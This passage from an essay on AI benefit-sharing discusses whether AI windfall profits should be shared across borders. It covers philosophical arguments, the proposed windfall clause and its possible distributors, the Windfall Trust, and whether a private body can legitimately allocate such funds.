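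Rawls described his opponents as caring about "the well-being of individuals and not the justice of societies". *Global Justice and Domestic Institutions*, a set of course notes on the dispute, calls this contrast misleading because his opponents also care about whether the global system is just. But it accepts that the two approaches differ, and the difference would affect how a windfall is spent. A follower of Rawls might spend it on courts, schools and tax offices in badly governed countries until these worked, and then stop. A follower of Beitz or Pogge, two of those opponents, could pay poor people directly and keep paying them.

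### Which reasons for sharing cross borders

Some reasons for sharing AI's gains apply worldwide, whichever side is right about Rawls. The clearest is shared risk, which supports equal payments because a catastrophe would kill a billionaire and a subsistence farmer alike.

Public funding of research mainly supports claims by taxpayers in rich countries. Writers everywhere have a claim because AI is trained on their text, but this favours languages with a lot of text online. Workers everywhere have a claim for lost income, though it is larger where wages are high.

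Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. These appeal to human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the shared history of human knowledge, and injustice in the global economy. They don't think any one argument succeeds in every case, but they think the five together are enough.

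Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights begins with the Universal Declaration of 1948, which gives everyone a right to share in "scientific advancement and its benefits". People also have rights to food, health, education and shelter, and technology is often the best practical way to provide these. They admit that the argument is "capped", because it loses its force once people's basic needs are met. It therefore gives a comfortable American no claim to the money, and it supports giving priority to the poorest much better than it supports equal payments.

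They raise two more difficulties. The argument may cover only technologies that people need for their basic rights, and in 2026 they thought most ordinary uses of AI did not yet meet that condition. It is also unclear why the duty should fall on a company, since the declaration's drafters had mainly states in mind.

The country where A is based does not have an obviously better claim to the money than the rest of the world. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists contributors to AI's value in many countries, including workers, users, writers, and suppliers of energy and raw materials. A country's power to tax A does not determine how much of the money it deserves to keep.

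A practical reason to send windfall money abroad is that countries that cannot tax the company have few other ways to obtain a share. The United States could tax an American company to help displaced American workers, but that would not help workers elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues regard the clause's ability to reach other countries as one of its main advantages over national taxes. Poor countries would be unwise to rely on rich ones to pass on their tax revenue, since only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues.

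### Designing a distributor

Someone would have to apply whichever rule the signatories chose. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed four criteria for a distributor:

- Effectiveness: it should achieve a lot with the money.
- Accountability: powerful people should not be able to divert it.
- Legitimacy: the people it is meant to help should have some say.
- Acceptance by firms: companies should be willing to sign.

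These criteria can conflict. Experts may spend money more effectively than elected representatives but have less right to decide. Companies may be more willing to sign if they can influence the spending, but such influence weakens accountability and may make their rivals more afraid of losing the race.

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors. The first, a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would aim to do the most good per dollar. Its managers would be experts in fields such as public health and economics, and would fund only projects backed by strong evidence. They would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own. Several managers would have to agree to each grant, and limits on grant size would reduce the damage if someone bribed them.

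The fund would also need oversight. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The sketch includes a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which the charity's own rules give an outside body the right to inspect its work and sue it.

The second sketch, a Windfall Trust, would make all living people, or perhaps all adults, equal beneficiaries. It could pay them cash or invest for later generations. Having several trusts in different countries would make it harder for one government to seize the money, and payments could bypass any trust that became corrupt. The trust might also use its money to buy the company or some of its technology, which would return part of the windfall to shareholders. That might persuade more companies to sign the clause, but a high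 price could undo much of the sharing.

The third, an AI for Good Fund, would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, such as ending hunger. Separate teams, which O'Keefe and colleagues call pods, would work on health, the environment and infrastructure. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would share control of the board that would create, fund and close the teams.

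The fund might need A's own systems, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that A could supply them and subtract their value from its debt, as long as a team had asked for them. The contract would have to specify how to value them, because if A charged $100 for a service that cost it $20 to provide, it could cancel $100 of debt by spending $20.

None of the three sketches is designed mainly to compensate people according to their losses, though O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that one team in the AI for Good Fund could work on unemployment. The team might pay people for useful activities that no market rewards, such as studying or helping in their community.

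### The Windfall Trust

The second sketch gave its name to a real organisation. The Future of Life Institute took up the idea of a fund that belonged to all of humanity and worked on its legal structure, investment rules and methods of payment. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, it was turning the project into a separate nonprofit in late 2024. Unlike the trust in the 2020 sketch, the new trust would pay the most vulnerable people first and work towards a minimum income for everyone.

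Anna Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, makes the case in *The Missing Institution*. Like Sanders, she treats the knowledge behind AI as a common inheritance, but she concludes that everyone in the world should receive a dividend from it. If AI companies want broad exemptions from copyright law, society could ask for a living income in exchange. The system could also start with the poorest communities, before there was enough money for everyone.

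Yelizarova contrasts Alaska's dividend, which the state can cut, with the more secure one paid by the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. The tribe pays members between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. Children's shares stay in trust until they are adults, and are often released only after they take a course in managing money. But this protection depends on a government with its own laws and courts, which a fund for the whole world would lack.

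Yelizarova also doubts that the original windfall clause would raise enough. The essay's alternatives include early ownership stakes, taxes that governments pay into an international fund, and charges on large companies that automate many jobs. Each would need cooperation that doesn't yet exist.

The Windfall Trust has since moved closer to governments and wants to help countries prepare their own plans. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents an organised collection of policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI, ranging from short-term job losses to a lasting fall in the value of human work. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes the trust as a "policy accelerator" and Brown as its founder and chief executive.

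One of the grants OpenAI announced in August 2026 supports the trust's working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, along with a new group on international coordination. This work is useful preparation, but the trust is still far from being a fund with ten billion owners. If it ever distributed the money, it would also have to show that it was independent of OpenAI, which might be among the companies that owed it money.

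### Sharing access as well as money

People can also benefit from a technology by using it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast obstetric forceps with the modern seat belt. The Chamberlen family of London developed forceps for difficult births in the early seventeenth century and kept them secret for more than three generations, so only their own patients benefited. An engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt in 1959, and the company let other manufacturers use the design for free. Even if the Chamberlens had given all their profits to the poor, women they didn't treat would still have died for lack of forceps.

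Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing money, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing what people need to build them, such as computing power and data. Money is the most flexible, since people can use it to buy access to AI or anything else. But a $20 monthly subscription costs at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Even free access does little for the third or so of the world's people who have no reliable internet connection until someone pays for cables, electricity and devices.

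Access also carries risks that cash doesn't. A powerful model could help someone design a biological weapon, and a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of money, technology transfer and training with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It covers far more than a windfall clause, but its parts can conflict because the most capable systems may be both the most useful and the most dangerous to share.

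Powerful countries also have their own reasons for sharing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the American government could offer money or monitored access to persuade other states to join a coalition for safe AI development. This could make everyone safer, but it would change who receives the benefits, because a country that makes equipment for chip factories would have much more to offer the coalition than Malawi.

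Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing on such terms to strengthen the United States and China. They point out that developing countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have usually not received their share of the resulting products, and that most have gained little from outer space despite promises that its exploration would benefit all humankind.

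Wiaterek and Snoeij identify four obstacles to fairer sharing:

- Governments treat AI as a matter of national security.
- Countries have no common rules on access and intellectual property.
- Companies see little profit in poorer markets.
- Many countries lack the necessary infrastructure and skills.

These obstacles mostly limit access to AI rather than cash payments, which is a point in favour of the simpler windfall clause. But cash alone would leave poor countries dependent on foreign systems. Wiaterek and Snoeij therefore want countries with bargaining power to demand better terms, and suggest India as one such country. It was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025.

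### Whether a private body may choose

A distributor with $488 billion a year would have more money than most governments, and nobody would have voted for it. The OpenAI Foundation already raises this problem on a smaller scale. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants, partly to help with job losses from AI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Two months later, its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* set out plans to study windfall mechanisms and public wealth funds. The foundation may choose good projects, but the people who lose their jobs have no vote on its board.

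O'Keefe and colleagues accept that democratic governments often have a better right to distribute wealth, but argue that a windfall clause doesn't prevent a government from taxing the same profits. They also think a well-designed global tax should replace the clause, and an independent body could decide whether a particular tax was good enough. If governments spent the money better than charities, the distributor could give it to governments.

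They suggest letting individuals challenge the distributor in court, letting people elect some of its decision-makers, and giving international organisations influence over its spending. Worldwide elections would be difficult to hold, especially in countries that don't allow free elections, and international organisations mostly represent governments rather than the people they govern.

The objection is strongest when a distributor operates within a democracy, whose voters could have made the decision themselves, and weaker for a global scheme. The American Congress has every right to decide how to spend American taxes, but a farmer in Malawi has no more say in Congress than in a private fund. Giving the money to Malawi's government might give the farmer more influence, but officials might keep the money. Dennis and colleagues see risks both in letting outsiders allocate large sums within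 a country and in leaving the allocation to local governments.

A distributor needs less legitimacy if it has less to decide. If the contract required the same payment to every adult in the world's poorest districts, managers would still have to identify the districts and deliver the money, but they could not favour their friends' projects. The contract could reserve a tenth of the money for research, disease control and other things that cash payments would not cover. That tenth would be $49 billion a year, so the managers who spent it would still need outside inspection and limits on what they could approve.
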